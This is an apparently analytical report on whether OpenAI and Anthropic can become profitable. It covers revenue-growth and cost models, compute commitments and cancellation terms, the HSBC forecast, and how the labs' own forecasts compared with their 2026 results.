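Fading growth only briefly delays profit for a company that is already close to break-even, but it prevents a company that starts with costs of $1.50 per dollar of revenue from ever making one. The second company's costs would fall to $1.11 per dollar of revenue over the first 14 months and then rise again. Someone watching its accounts during those 14 months could easily conclude that a profit was near.

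OpenAI's latest adjusted figures put it in the last row. With revenue growth fading as in the example, it could break even only if its costs grew by no more than about 54 percent a year, and at that rate breaking even would take about two years. Its costs have recently been growing much faster.

The result depends heavily on k, because halving k doubles the maximum gain. With k = 0.25, the company can break even if it starts out spending up to $1.81 per dollar of revenue, but with k = 1 the limit is $1.16. Forecasters probably can't measure k from a few quarters of data. Anthropic's quarterly growth, for example, faded steadily in 2025 and then more than doubled at the start of 2026.

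### Repeated surges and slower costs

The same model can show how often new surges would have to come for a lab to break even. Suppose each surge returns revenue growth to its starting rate of 1.26, after which growth fades as before. A lab with OpenAI's cost ratio of $2.09 breaks even after about 2.3 years if surges come every year, and after more than six years if they come every two years. If they come every three years, the lab never breaks even, because its cost ratio rises more between surges than it falls during them.

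The two revenue surges that You and Bye identify, from ChatGPT and from coding agents, began about three years apart. The model probably underestimates revenue growth between them, since OpenAI's revenue kept growing 3.2-fold a year for most of that time. Even so, OpenAI seems to need either another surge or much slower cost growth to make a profit soon.

The example assumes that costs keep doubling every year even after revenue has almost stopped growing, but a lab would presumably try to cut back before then. If cost growth faded at the same rate as revenue growth, the growth gap would shrink but never become negative. The total gain would be (g₀ − h)/k = 1.12, so a lab could break even from starting costs of up to $3.06 per dollar of revenue, instead of $1.35. Starting from OpenAI's $2.09, breaking even would take a little over two years. But a lab can slow its costs this way only if it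 has not already promised to pay for the compute.

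## What committed compute will cost relative to revenue

Both labs have promised to pay for a lot of compute. They have to order it long before they need it, so their contracts already fix part of their future costs. A forecaster can therefore know more about a lab's compute bill in 2028 than about its sales that year. It is harder to estimate how much revenue each dollar of compute will bring in.

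### What Anthropic has promised to pay

MarketWatch reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2 put its commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. By the next amendment, eight days later, the total had grown to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Date of filing | Total, $ billion | Due October 2026 to September 2027 | Due by the end of 2030 |
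|---|---|---|---|
| November 2 | 895.4 | 69.8 | 447.5 |
| November 10 | 900.9 | 70.7 | 451.6 |

Anthropic left the total blank in its first filing, on October 26, and Kahn put the commitments at as much as $750 billion at the time. Some of the increase since then came from larger deals. The commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week, according to Rijo. The rest may partly reflect a fuller count. The November 2 total still leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, EconoTimes reported.

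Under the latest schedule, Anthropic's payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030, then about $30 billion a year through 2045. They drop because Anthropic has signed fewer contracts that far ahead, which doesn't mean it expects to need less compute.

The $70.7 billion due in the first year is 79 percent more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter compute expense. If the expense grew steadily and reached that total over those four quarters, it would grow by about 25 percent a quarter, compared with 64 and 77 percent in the last two. The commitments are a minimum, though, and Anthropic can rent more at short notice. Anthropic will also pay for any chips it buys before it records most of the expense.

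### What OpenAI has signed and what it plans

OpenAI's figures mix plans with contracts. The company told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July report put the projection at $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). The latest figure, from a July presentation, is about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Stan cautions that the February figure may have covered fewer kinds of cost.

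OpenAI's disclosed compute contracts total less than its planned spending. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated the contracts would cost $614 billion by 2030 and peak at $184 billion a year in 2031. If his estimate and OpenAI's plan cover the same costs, OpenAI has yet to sign contracts for about $242 billion of its planned spending and could still drop it. The timing of the contracted spending is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not disclosed when it will spend the $250 billion it promised Microsoft, according to *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张).

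OpenAI's planned spending is very large even compared with its own revenue forecast. The July presentation puts revenue at about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate between those years, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, and compute and infrastructure would cost $1.13 per dollar of revenue. Some of that spending would pay for equipment that OpenAI uses after 2030, so its operating results would be better than this ratio suggests, but an operating profit before 2029 or 2030 would still be unlikely under the plan.

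### Which contracts the labs can cancel

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $671.5 billion in compute contracts for Anthropic, excluding most data-center leases. It classifies $441.7 billion of this, about two-thirds, as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

The non-cancelable part includes minimum payments to three cloud companies: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes these whether or not it uses the compute, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. AIStockWire adds that Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem. Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments if its own customers left.

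Anthropic has more freedom over deals that haven't started. About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total comes with a right to terminate, or with conditions such as the partner obtaining finance or permits, according to Yicai's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026).

Much less is public about OpenAI. Suppliers' filings and company announcements give no cancellation terms for its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which total $688 billion. OpenAI can partly cancel its other $42.4 billion of contracts, which are with CoreWeave and Cerebras.

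AIStockWire lists no resale terms for either lab. Resale can work, since SpaceX develops its own AI models and still rents compute to Anthropic. Resale would help a lab that had lost customers to a rival, because the rival would probably want the compute. If demand for AI fell everywhere, every lab would try to sell at once, and the price would be low.

### Why compute could take a smaller share of revenue

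In May 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab* reported that Anthropic had spent 71 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. The actual second-quarter figure was 48 cents, because revenue was 6 percent higher than projected and compute expense was about 9 percent lower.

The fall began earlier and was larger than those two quarters suggest. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from a ratio Tully gives, and the third-quarter figure comes from the growth in compute expense that MarketWatch reports.

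| Quarter | Anthropic's compute expense per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.48 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.45 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $0.58 |

Even after rising in the latest quarter, the cost was about 60 percent lower than a year before. But SpaceX's reduced fee lowered the cost in the second quarter. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted by Techopedia, called the reduction a one-time discount. If the discount was $0.75 billion, as in the earlier example, compute would have cost 55 cents per dollar of revenue without it.

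In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that compute drawing one megawatt of electricity costs a lab about $10 million to $15 million a year. He puts Anthropic's revenue per megawatt at as much as $50 million. At that level of revenue, compute costs 20 to 30 cents per dollar of revenue.

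Those figures describe inference at its most profitable, and Dylan Patel expects labs to spend the surplus on training. His estimates of Anthropic's capacity, just under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and more than 5 at the end, allow a rough check on the company as a whole. If capacity grew steadily, Anthropic had about 3.5 gigawatts in the middle of the third quarter, and its annualized revenue was about $19 million per megawatt, against $11 million of compute expense. The expense fits his range. Revenue per megawatt is far below $50 million, presumably because much of the compute goes to research and earns nothing yet.

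Better chips should also help. Dylan Patel says the newest ones do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. That would raise a lab's revenue per megawatt unless the price of that work fell by the same factor, which could happen given how fast AI prices have been falling.

Finally, Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Nolan reports that much of that capacity would come from Anthropic Direct, its program to set up dedicated data centers with partners. The company has said only that short-term compute costs "significantly more". If the premium was 50 percent, buying the third quarter's $5.0 billion of short-term compute under long-term contracts would have saved $1.7 billion. Compute would then have cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the same as in the second quarter. Even a 13 percent premium would account for the whole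 operating loss.

### Why the share could stay high

Anthropic will save that money only if it stops needing compute at short notice, and OpenAI's experience suggests this is difficult. OpenAI also had to buy more expensive compute quickly in 2025 because demand exceeded its expectations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Its adjusted gross margin was 33 percent, below its target of 46 percent. The shortfall was about $1.7 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, though expensive compute may not explain all of it.

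According to Yicai, Anthropic warns that some partners depend on outside financing to build its data centers, and that tighter credit could delay this long-term capacity, reduce it or make it more expensive. If that happened while demand was high, Anthropic would probably have to rent capacity at short notice again.

Long-term compute is not always cheaper. Part of the price of short-term compute pays for the freedom to stop using it. If short-term compute costs 50 percent more than compute under a five-year contract, the contract is cheaper only if the lab needs the compute for more than two-thirds of the term, or three years and four months.

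Competition for compute could raise prices for everyone. Dylan Patel points out that anyone can now rent chips, run a free Chinese model on them and earn more than the compute costs, so prices have begun to rise. He expects that labs will have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt if they want most of the world's compute by 2028. If a megawatt costs $25 million and earns $50 million, compute costs 50 cents per dollar of revenue before any research. He also thinks revenue per megawatt could stop growing if labs hold back their best models for safety reasons.

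Rising compute prices are less of a problem for a lab that has already signed long contracts at fixed prices, and they give it an advantage over rivals that have to pay more for the same compute. If the shortage ends and prices fall, the lab must keep paying the old price while its rivals pay less.

The most serious objection is that Anthropic owes much of the money even if demand falls, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic limits this risk by planning for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Taken literally, that leaves about a one-in-ten chance that revenue will fall short of the plan.

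### How much revenue the commitments require

Suppose a lab has committed to $100 billion of compute a year. To keep compute at 56 cents per dollar of revenue, it needs revenue of 100/0.56, or about $179 billion. It would need more revenue to bring compute below 56 cents per dollar.

Whether it makes an operating profit also depends on its other costs. If these take a share o of revenue and the lab pays K for compute, it breaks even at revenue of

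R = K / (1 − o)

In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than compute were about 37 cents per dollar of revenue, counting only a quarter of the yearly donation charge. At that share, the lab breaks even when compute costs 63 cents per dollar of revenue, so $100 billion of compute requires about $159 billion of revenue.

| Compute per $1 of revenue | Revenue needed for $100 billion of compute | Operating result, $ billion |
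|---|---|---|
| $0.71 | $141 billion | −11 |
| $0.56 | $179 billion | 13 |
| $0.48 | $208 billion | 31 |

If the lab expects $179 billion of revenue and a $13 billion profit, and can't reduce any of its costs, it makes a loss once revenue is more than 7 percent below forecast. A 20 percent shortfall would produce a loss of about $23 billion. The lab could avoid that loss by canceling $23 billion of compute, so even a right to cancel a quarter of its contracts would be valuable if the lab could use it quickly.

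By the same rough calculation, Anthropic would need about $112 billion of revenue to break even over the 12 months to September 2027 if the $70.7 billion due in that period were its whole compute expense. Its revenue would have to grow by about 15 percent a quarter from the previous section's fourth-quarter estimate of $22.6 billion. That is much slower than its recent growth, so the first year of commitments doesn't look dangerous unless growth stops or Anthropic rents a lot more compute.

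The following years are more demanding because payments of $117 billion a year would require about $186 billion of revenue, more than twice Anthropic's run-rate at the end of October. Anthropic has time to reach that revenue, and it had well over $100 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it went public, so it could survive several years of losses. A forecast of its operating profit would still have to include those losses.

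### HSBC's forecast for OpenAI

*OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the bank HSBC's November 2025 forecast for OpenAI. HSBC started with the contracts OpenAI had announced, including new ones for $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. It estimated that cloud and AI infrastructure would cost OpenAI $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030, with data-center rental alone costing $620 billion.

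HSBC projected that OpenAI's revenue would exceed $213 billion in 2030. It assumed that 44 percent of the world's adults would use OpenAI's products by then, up from 10 percent in 2025, that a larger share of users would pay, and that AI companies would win some of the digital advertising market. HSBC concluded that OpenAI would still be unprofitable in 2030 and would need another $207 billion of funding by then.

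The funding gap is very sensitive to the cost estimate, because it is the difference between much larger numbers. If infrastructure costs 10 percent less than HSBC assumed, the gap shrinks by $79 billion, or 38 percent. Replacing HSBC's $792 billion with Bernstein's $614 billion of signed deals would reduce the gap to about $29 billion, while using OpenAI's own $856 billion would increase it to $271 billion. These figures cover slightly different periods and kinds of cost, but the gap clearly depends a lot on whether a forecaster counts contracts or plans. Revenue matters as much, since HSBC estimated that doubling the share of users who pay, from 10 to 20 percent, would add $194 billion in revenue.

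HSBC noted that OpenAI had signed its latest deals without raising new money, but the company has since raised $122 billion, in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported another $11 billion in November. Together these rounds would cover almost two-thirds of the gap if HSBC had assumed none of this money. But investors may be getting more cautious, since OpenAI had reportedly lowered its target for the November round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

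OpenAI's commitments have also grown since HSBC made its forecast. Its contract with Amazon is now worth $138 billion over eight years, $100 billion more than before. OpenAI plans to burn $278 billion of cash by 2030, more than the gap HSBC forecast, even though it expects far more revenue than HSBC did.

OpenAI's revenue has so far been higher than HSBC's 2030 figure of $213 billion seemed to require. Growth at a constant annual rate from $13.1 billion in 2025 would have meant about $23 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI's run-rate had already reached $40 billion by August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). If OpenAI books the $36 billion it forecast for 2026, it can reach HSBC's figure by growing 56 percent a year. That would be much slower than its growth over 2026 as a whole, but much faster than its growth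 in October and November, when its run-rate hardly changed.

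## How forecasts of profitability have turned out

HSBC's forecast has so far underestimated both OpenAI's revenue and its commitments. OpenAI's yearly revenue has also matched or beaten the company's own forecasts, but its spending has exceeded them by much more. Anthropic's forecasts of its own finances were too pessimistic.

The table compares the main forecasts with what had happened by early December 2026. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) and The Decoder give the forecasts from 2025.

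| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | No annual profit before 2028 | Operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first three quarters of 2026 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Cash burn of about a third of revenue in 2026 | Positive cash flow of about 18% of revenue in the first three quarters |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
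| Anthropic, May 2026 | Second-quarter operating profit of $559 million, probably before pay in shares | Adjusted profit of about $2.2 billion; operating profit of $974 million |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | An adjusted profit in the third quarter | $2.46 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Revenue of $13 billion in 2025 | $13.1 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Cash burn of 57% of revenue in 2026 | About 129%, on the company's latest forecast |
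| OpenAI, February 2026 | Revenue of $30 billion in 2026 | About $35 billion, on the latest forecast |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Cash burn of $25 billion in 2026 | About $45 billion, on the latest forecast |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Run-rate of at least $70 billion at the end of the year | About $50 billion at the end of November |

### Anthropic did better than it expected

Anthropic told investors in the summer of 2025 not to expect an annual profit before 2028. This guidance covered full years, so the company's profitable second quarter in 2026 doesn't contradict it. With fourth-quarter revenue of about $22.6 billion, Anthropic would make an operating profit for all of 2026 only if its total costs rose by no more than 22 percent from the third quarter. If it took no further donation charge, its other costs could rise by 37 percent. An operating profit for the year still seems unlikely,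 because Anthropic's stock market listing may bring a large charge for share awards.

The guidance looks less accurate if "profit" meant adjusted profit. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $4.08 billion over the first three quarters. Unless its adjusted loss in the fourth quarter was larger than that, it will have made an adjusted profit for the year, two years earlier than it told investors to expect.

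Anthropic's cash forecast was too pessimistic. According to Smith, the company expected to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9 percent in 2027, but it took in about $3.45 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, reports another $2.6 billion of positive cash flow in the third quarter. If both figures are after equipment purchases, they total about 18 percent of revenue.

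Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 6 percent higher than it had projected in May. It had also projected an operating profit of $559 million, but it is unclear which costs that covered. CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026) notes that Anthropic had previously excluded share-based pay from the adjusted profits it gave investors. If the projection also excluded it, the comparable result is the adjusted profit of about $2.2 billion, roughly four times the projection. If the projection included all costs, the comparable result is $974 million, which is 74 percent higher than projected.

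The fourfold error came from fairly small errors in projected revenue and costs, which were large compared with the projected profit because Anthropic was close to break-even. Anthropic had projected costs of about $10.3 billion, and its adjusted costs were about $9.4 billion, or 10 percent lower. The higher revenue added about $0.7 billion to profit and the lower costs added about $1.0 billion; more than half of the cost saving was on compute. Anthropic made the projection when part of the quarter was already over, so a forecaster working a year ahead should expect to do much worse.

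### OpenAI has raised its cash burn forecasts several times

In its 2024 plan, OpenAI expected its first profit in 2029. In early 2025, it forecast that 2029 would also be the first year it took in more cash than it spent, but it has since moved that date to 2030. The Decoder gives three sets of yearly cash forecasts, and the last column of the table adds them up. A minus sign means cash burn.

| Date of forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total, $ billion |
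|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −8 | −20 | −11 | +12 | +41 | +14 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −17 | −35 | −47 | −8 | +38 | −69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | −25 | −57 | −85 | −51 | +39 | −179 |
| May 2026 | | | | | | −305 |
| July 2026 | | | | | | −278 |
| December 2026 | −45 | −40 | | | | |

In early 2025, OpenAI expected to take in $14 billion more than it spent over these five years. By May 2026, it expected to burn $305 billion. The May and July totals, which Stan reports, are for free cash flow, so they may not be exactly comparable with the earlier rows. However, a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain much of a change this large.

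In all three sets of forecasts, OpenAI expected positive cash flow of about $40 billion in 2030, while its forecast for 2028 went from a burn of $11 billion to a burn of $85 billion. The recovery therefore has to be much steeper. In the forecast from early 2026, cash flow improves by $90 billion between 2029 and 2030, whereas the largest yearly improvement in the original forecast was $29 billion. The 2030 forecast deserves some suspicion because it has barely changed while the forecasts for earlier years have worsened, although OpenAI also expects far more revenue in 2030 than it used to.

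OpenAI has sometimes predicted its cash burn well. Its two forecasts for 2025 were $7 billion and $9 billion, and it burned about $8 billion. But early in 2026 it forecast that it would burn $25 billion that year, and it now expects to burn 80 percent more than that. The length of the forecast doesn't explain why the error for 2026 is so much larger.

Most of the extra spending is forecast for late in the year. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to 杨, a pace that would total about $15 billion for the year. To reach $45 billion, it would have to burn an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three quarters. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) also describes a sharp acceleration in the second half. Some of the money is going to a custom chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device, neither of which has probably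 earned much yet.

The drop in forecast burn from $305 billion to $278 billion between May and July is the only improvement in the series, and it is weak evidence about profit. The July presentation also put compute and infrastructure spending through 2030 at about $856 billion, up from a target of roughly $600 billion in February. Stan explains that planned spending can rise while expected burn falls because partners pay for much of the construction. OpenAI then pays those partners for using the data centers, so some of the cost reaches its operating results later.

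### OpenAI's results

The annual figures in the table come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The results for the first two quarters of 2026 come from *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), and the third-quarter loss comes from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). These losses all include pay in shares, and the adjusted losses are in a separate row.

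| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Total costs | 12.5 | 34.0 | 15.0 | 19.0 | 23.5 |
| Operating loss | −8.8 | −20.9 | −9.3 | −12.3 | −13.5 |
| Costs per $1 of revenue | $3.37 | $2.60 | $2.63 | $2.84 | $2.35 |
| Adjusted operating loss | – | – | – | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Adjusted costs per $1 of revenue | – | – | – | $2.51 | $2.09 |

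OpenAI lost $35.1 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, two-thirds more than in all of 2025. The *Financial Times*, which Dina cites for the third-quarter figure, noted that OpenAI's loss in that quarter alone was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding.

The same forecast can look accurate or badly wrong depending on the measure used to judge it. Smith reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion in 2025 and lose $9 billion. Its audited operating loss was more than twice that, at $20.9 billion on costs of $34 billion. But OpenAI had also forecast that it would burn $9 billion in cash, which was nearly right. Pay in shares and other costs that used no cash that year probably account for much of the difference. Anyone who read the $9 billion as an operating loss would have thought OpenAI was far closer to an operating profit than it was.

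OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that the company could break even if it wanted to. Her claim seems doubtful for operating profit, given the company's 2025 accounts. Without any research and development spending, OpenAI would still have had an operating loss of $1.7 billion that year, and would also have needed to cut sales and marketing by 30 percent to break even. Friar may have meant a measure that excludes pay in shares, or a later year with higher margins.

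### Three break-even dates for OpenAI

Applied to OpenAI's accounts at three points, the break-even formula gives three very different answers.

| Periods compared | Costs included | Growth gap | Break-even date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | All | 0.26 per year | March 2029 |
| First and second quarters of 2026 | All | −0.07 per quarter | None |
| Second and third quarters of 2026 | Adjusted | 0.18 per quarter | August 2027 |
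| Second and third quarters of 2026 | All | 0.19 per quarter | October 2027 |

Using the annual figures, the formula gave a break-even date of early 2029, close to OpenAI's own forecasts at the time. Six months later it gave no date, because costs had grown by 27 percent in the second quarter and revenue by only 18 percent. Revenue then grew by almost half in the third quarter, and break-even appeared to be about a year away.

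Using all costs instead of adjusted costs moves the latest date by only about six weeks, but mixing the two distorts the forecast more. News reports gave a second-quarter operating loss of $12.3 billion, including pay in shares, and a third-quarter adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. A forecaster who compared those figures would think the loss had fallen and put break-even in March 2027.

The first of these dates can't be checked until 2029, but the results so far for 2026 make it look less likely. If the growth gap had stayed at 0.26 a year, costs would have averaged about $2.07 per dollar of revenue over the first three quarters. They averaged $2.57, almost the same as in 2025. Cost growth slowed a little, from 2.7-fold a year to about 2.5-fold, but revenue growth slowed more, from 3.5-fold to about 2.6-fold.

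The 2027 dates are probably too early. OpenAI expects fourth-quarter revenue of nearly $13 billion, up about 30 percent, according to 杨. The growth gap would stay at 0.19 only if costs rose by about 8 percent, and they rose by 27 and 24 percent in the previous two quarters. If costs rise by another 24 percent, the gap will fall to 0.05 and the formula will put break-even around the end of 2030. OpenAI doesn't seem to expect to break even in 2027 either, since it forecasts that it will burn $40 billion that year.

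Averaging over a longer period gives a much later date. OpenAI's full cost ratio fell from 2.60 in 2025 to 2.35 in the third quarter of 2026, an average growth gap of about 0.023 per quarter. At that pace, OpenAI would break even in early 2036. This replaces the rough estimate of 2034 in the earlier section on growth rates, which relied on a guess about how much OpenAI's adjusted figures left out.

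OpenAI's target of 2029 or 2030 has changed far less than the formula's forecast, which moved from never to 2027 in one quarter. The target could still be wrong, and the yearly cash figures leading up to it have changed greatly. For Anthropic, annual growth rates for 2025 gave a better date than the company's guidance, but half-yearly figures gave a much worse one.

### Higher revenue forecasts came with higher costs

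OpenAI has tended to raise its revenue and cost forecasts together. In September 2025, The Information reported that ChatGPT's revenue was growing faster than OpenAI had projected six months before, but that the company expected its computing costs to rise even faster. OpenAI added about $80 billion to its expected cash burn through 2029. In February 2026, it raised its revenue forecasts through 2030 by about 27 percent and its expected cash burn by another $111 billion.

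OpenAI now expects to reach about $100 billion in annual revenue a year earlier than it did in the summer of 2025, but it does not expect its first profit any sooner. Back then, it forecast an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, roughly three-quarters of that year's revenue, which implies revenue of about $99 billion. It now expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027.

In the break-even formula, raising revenue and costs by the same proportion leaves the date unchanged, but OpenAI's expected costs have risen proportionally more than its expected revenue. Adding expected cash burn to expected revenue gives a rough measure of expected spending. For 2026, this measure rose 45 percent, from $55 billion in the February forecast to $80 billion in December, while the revenue forecast rose 17 percent. A forecaster who in February had correctly predicted the extra $5 billion of revenue but kept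 OpenAI's spending plan would have lowered the expected burn to $20 billion, less than half of what the company now expects.

One explanation is that a lab spends what it expects to earn. Friar said in December 2026 that OpenAI wants revenue to develop AI further, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). This also fits Amodei's account, since a lab that expects more demand will order more compute. But spending plans could also drive revenue forecasts, since a company that wants to spend more has to show investors more future revenue. OpenAI has often been raising money when it revised its forecasts. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI signed its large compute contracts on the assumption that annual revenue would soon reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

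Anthropic's second quarter is a partial exception, because its revenue was higher than projected and its costs were lower. A lab can't always spend an unexpected increase in revenue within the same quarter, especially when compute is scarce. Anthropic's costs rose 66 percent in the third quarter. Over a year or more, it seems safer to assume that unexpected revenue will bring considerable unexpected spending.

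Anthropic's cash flow for 2026 was better than it had forecast and OpenAI's was worse, so a rule that labs are too optimistic would have failed for Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than it could increase its spending, at least until the summer. OpenAI's revenue was only moderately higher than it had forecast, and its spending grew by much more.

### New models can upset a forecast within weeks

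OpenAI has had mixed success with its short-term revenue forecasts. In August 2026 it told investors that growth had picked up since it released new models in July, and its third-quarter results confirmed this. But it now looks likely to miss the run-rate of at least $70 billion that it forecast in October for the end of the year.

Huxiu links the October forecast to the success of GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September. At its release, GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's best model on a broad set of tests and cost 60 percent less per task. Nineteen days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which was nearly as good as its best model at a much lower price, and Google followed with several new models. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, accounted for 5.9 percent of estimated spending on the marketplace OpenRouter in the week to December 3, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra at the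 same point after its release. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, but this difference may help explain why OpenAI's forecast failed so quickly.

### What OpenAI's forecast for 2027 requires

In its latest forecast, OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion of cash in 2027, down from $57 billion in its February forecast. The improvement comes entirely from expected revenue, which rose from about $62 billion to $105 billion, while implied spending rose from $119 billion to $145 billion.

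If OpenAI starts 2027 with a run-rate of $50 billion and grows at a steady rate, its run-rate will have to grow 3.8-fold, to about $190 billion by December, for the year's revenue to total $105 billion. In 2026 the run-rate grew about 2.5-fold, from roughly $20 billion, and nearly all of that growth came before October.

Another year of 2.5-fold growth would bring OpenAI about $82 billion in revenue. If it kept to its spending plan, it would burn about $63 billion instead of $40 billion. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it could cover that, but it would use almost half of the money in one year.
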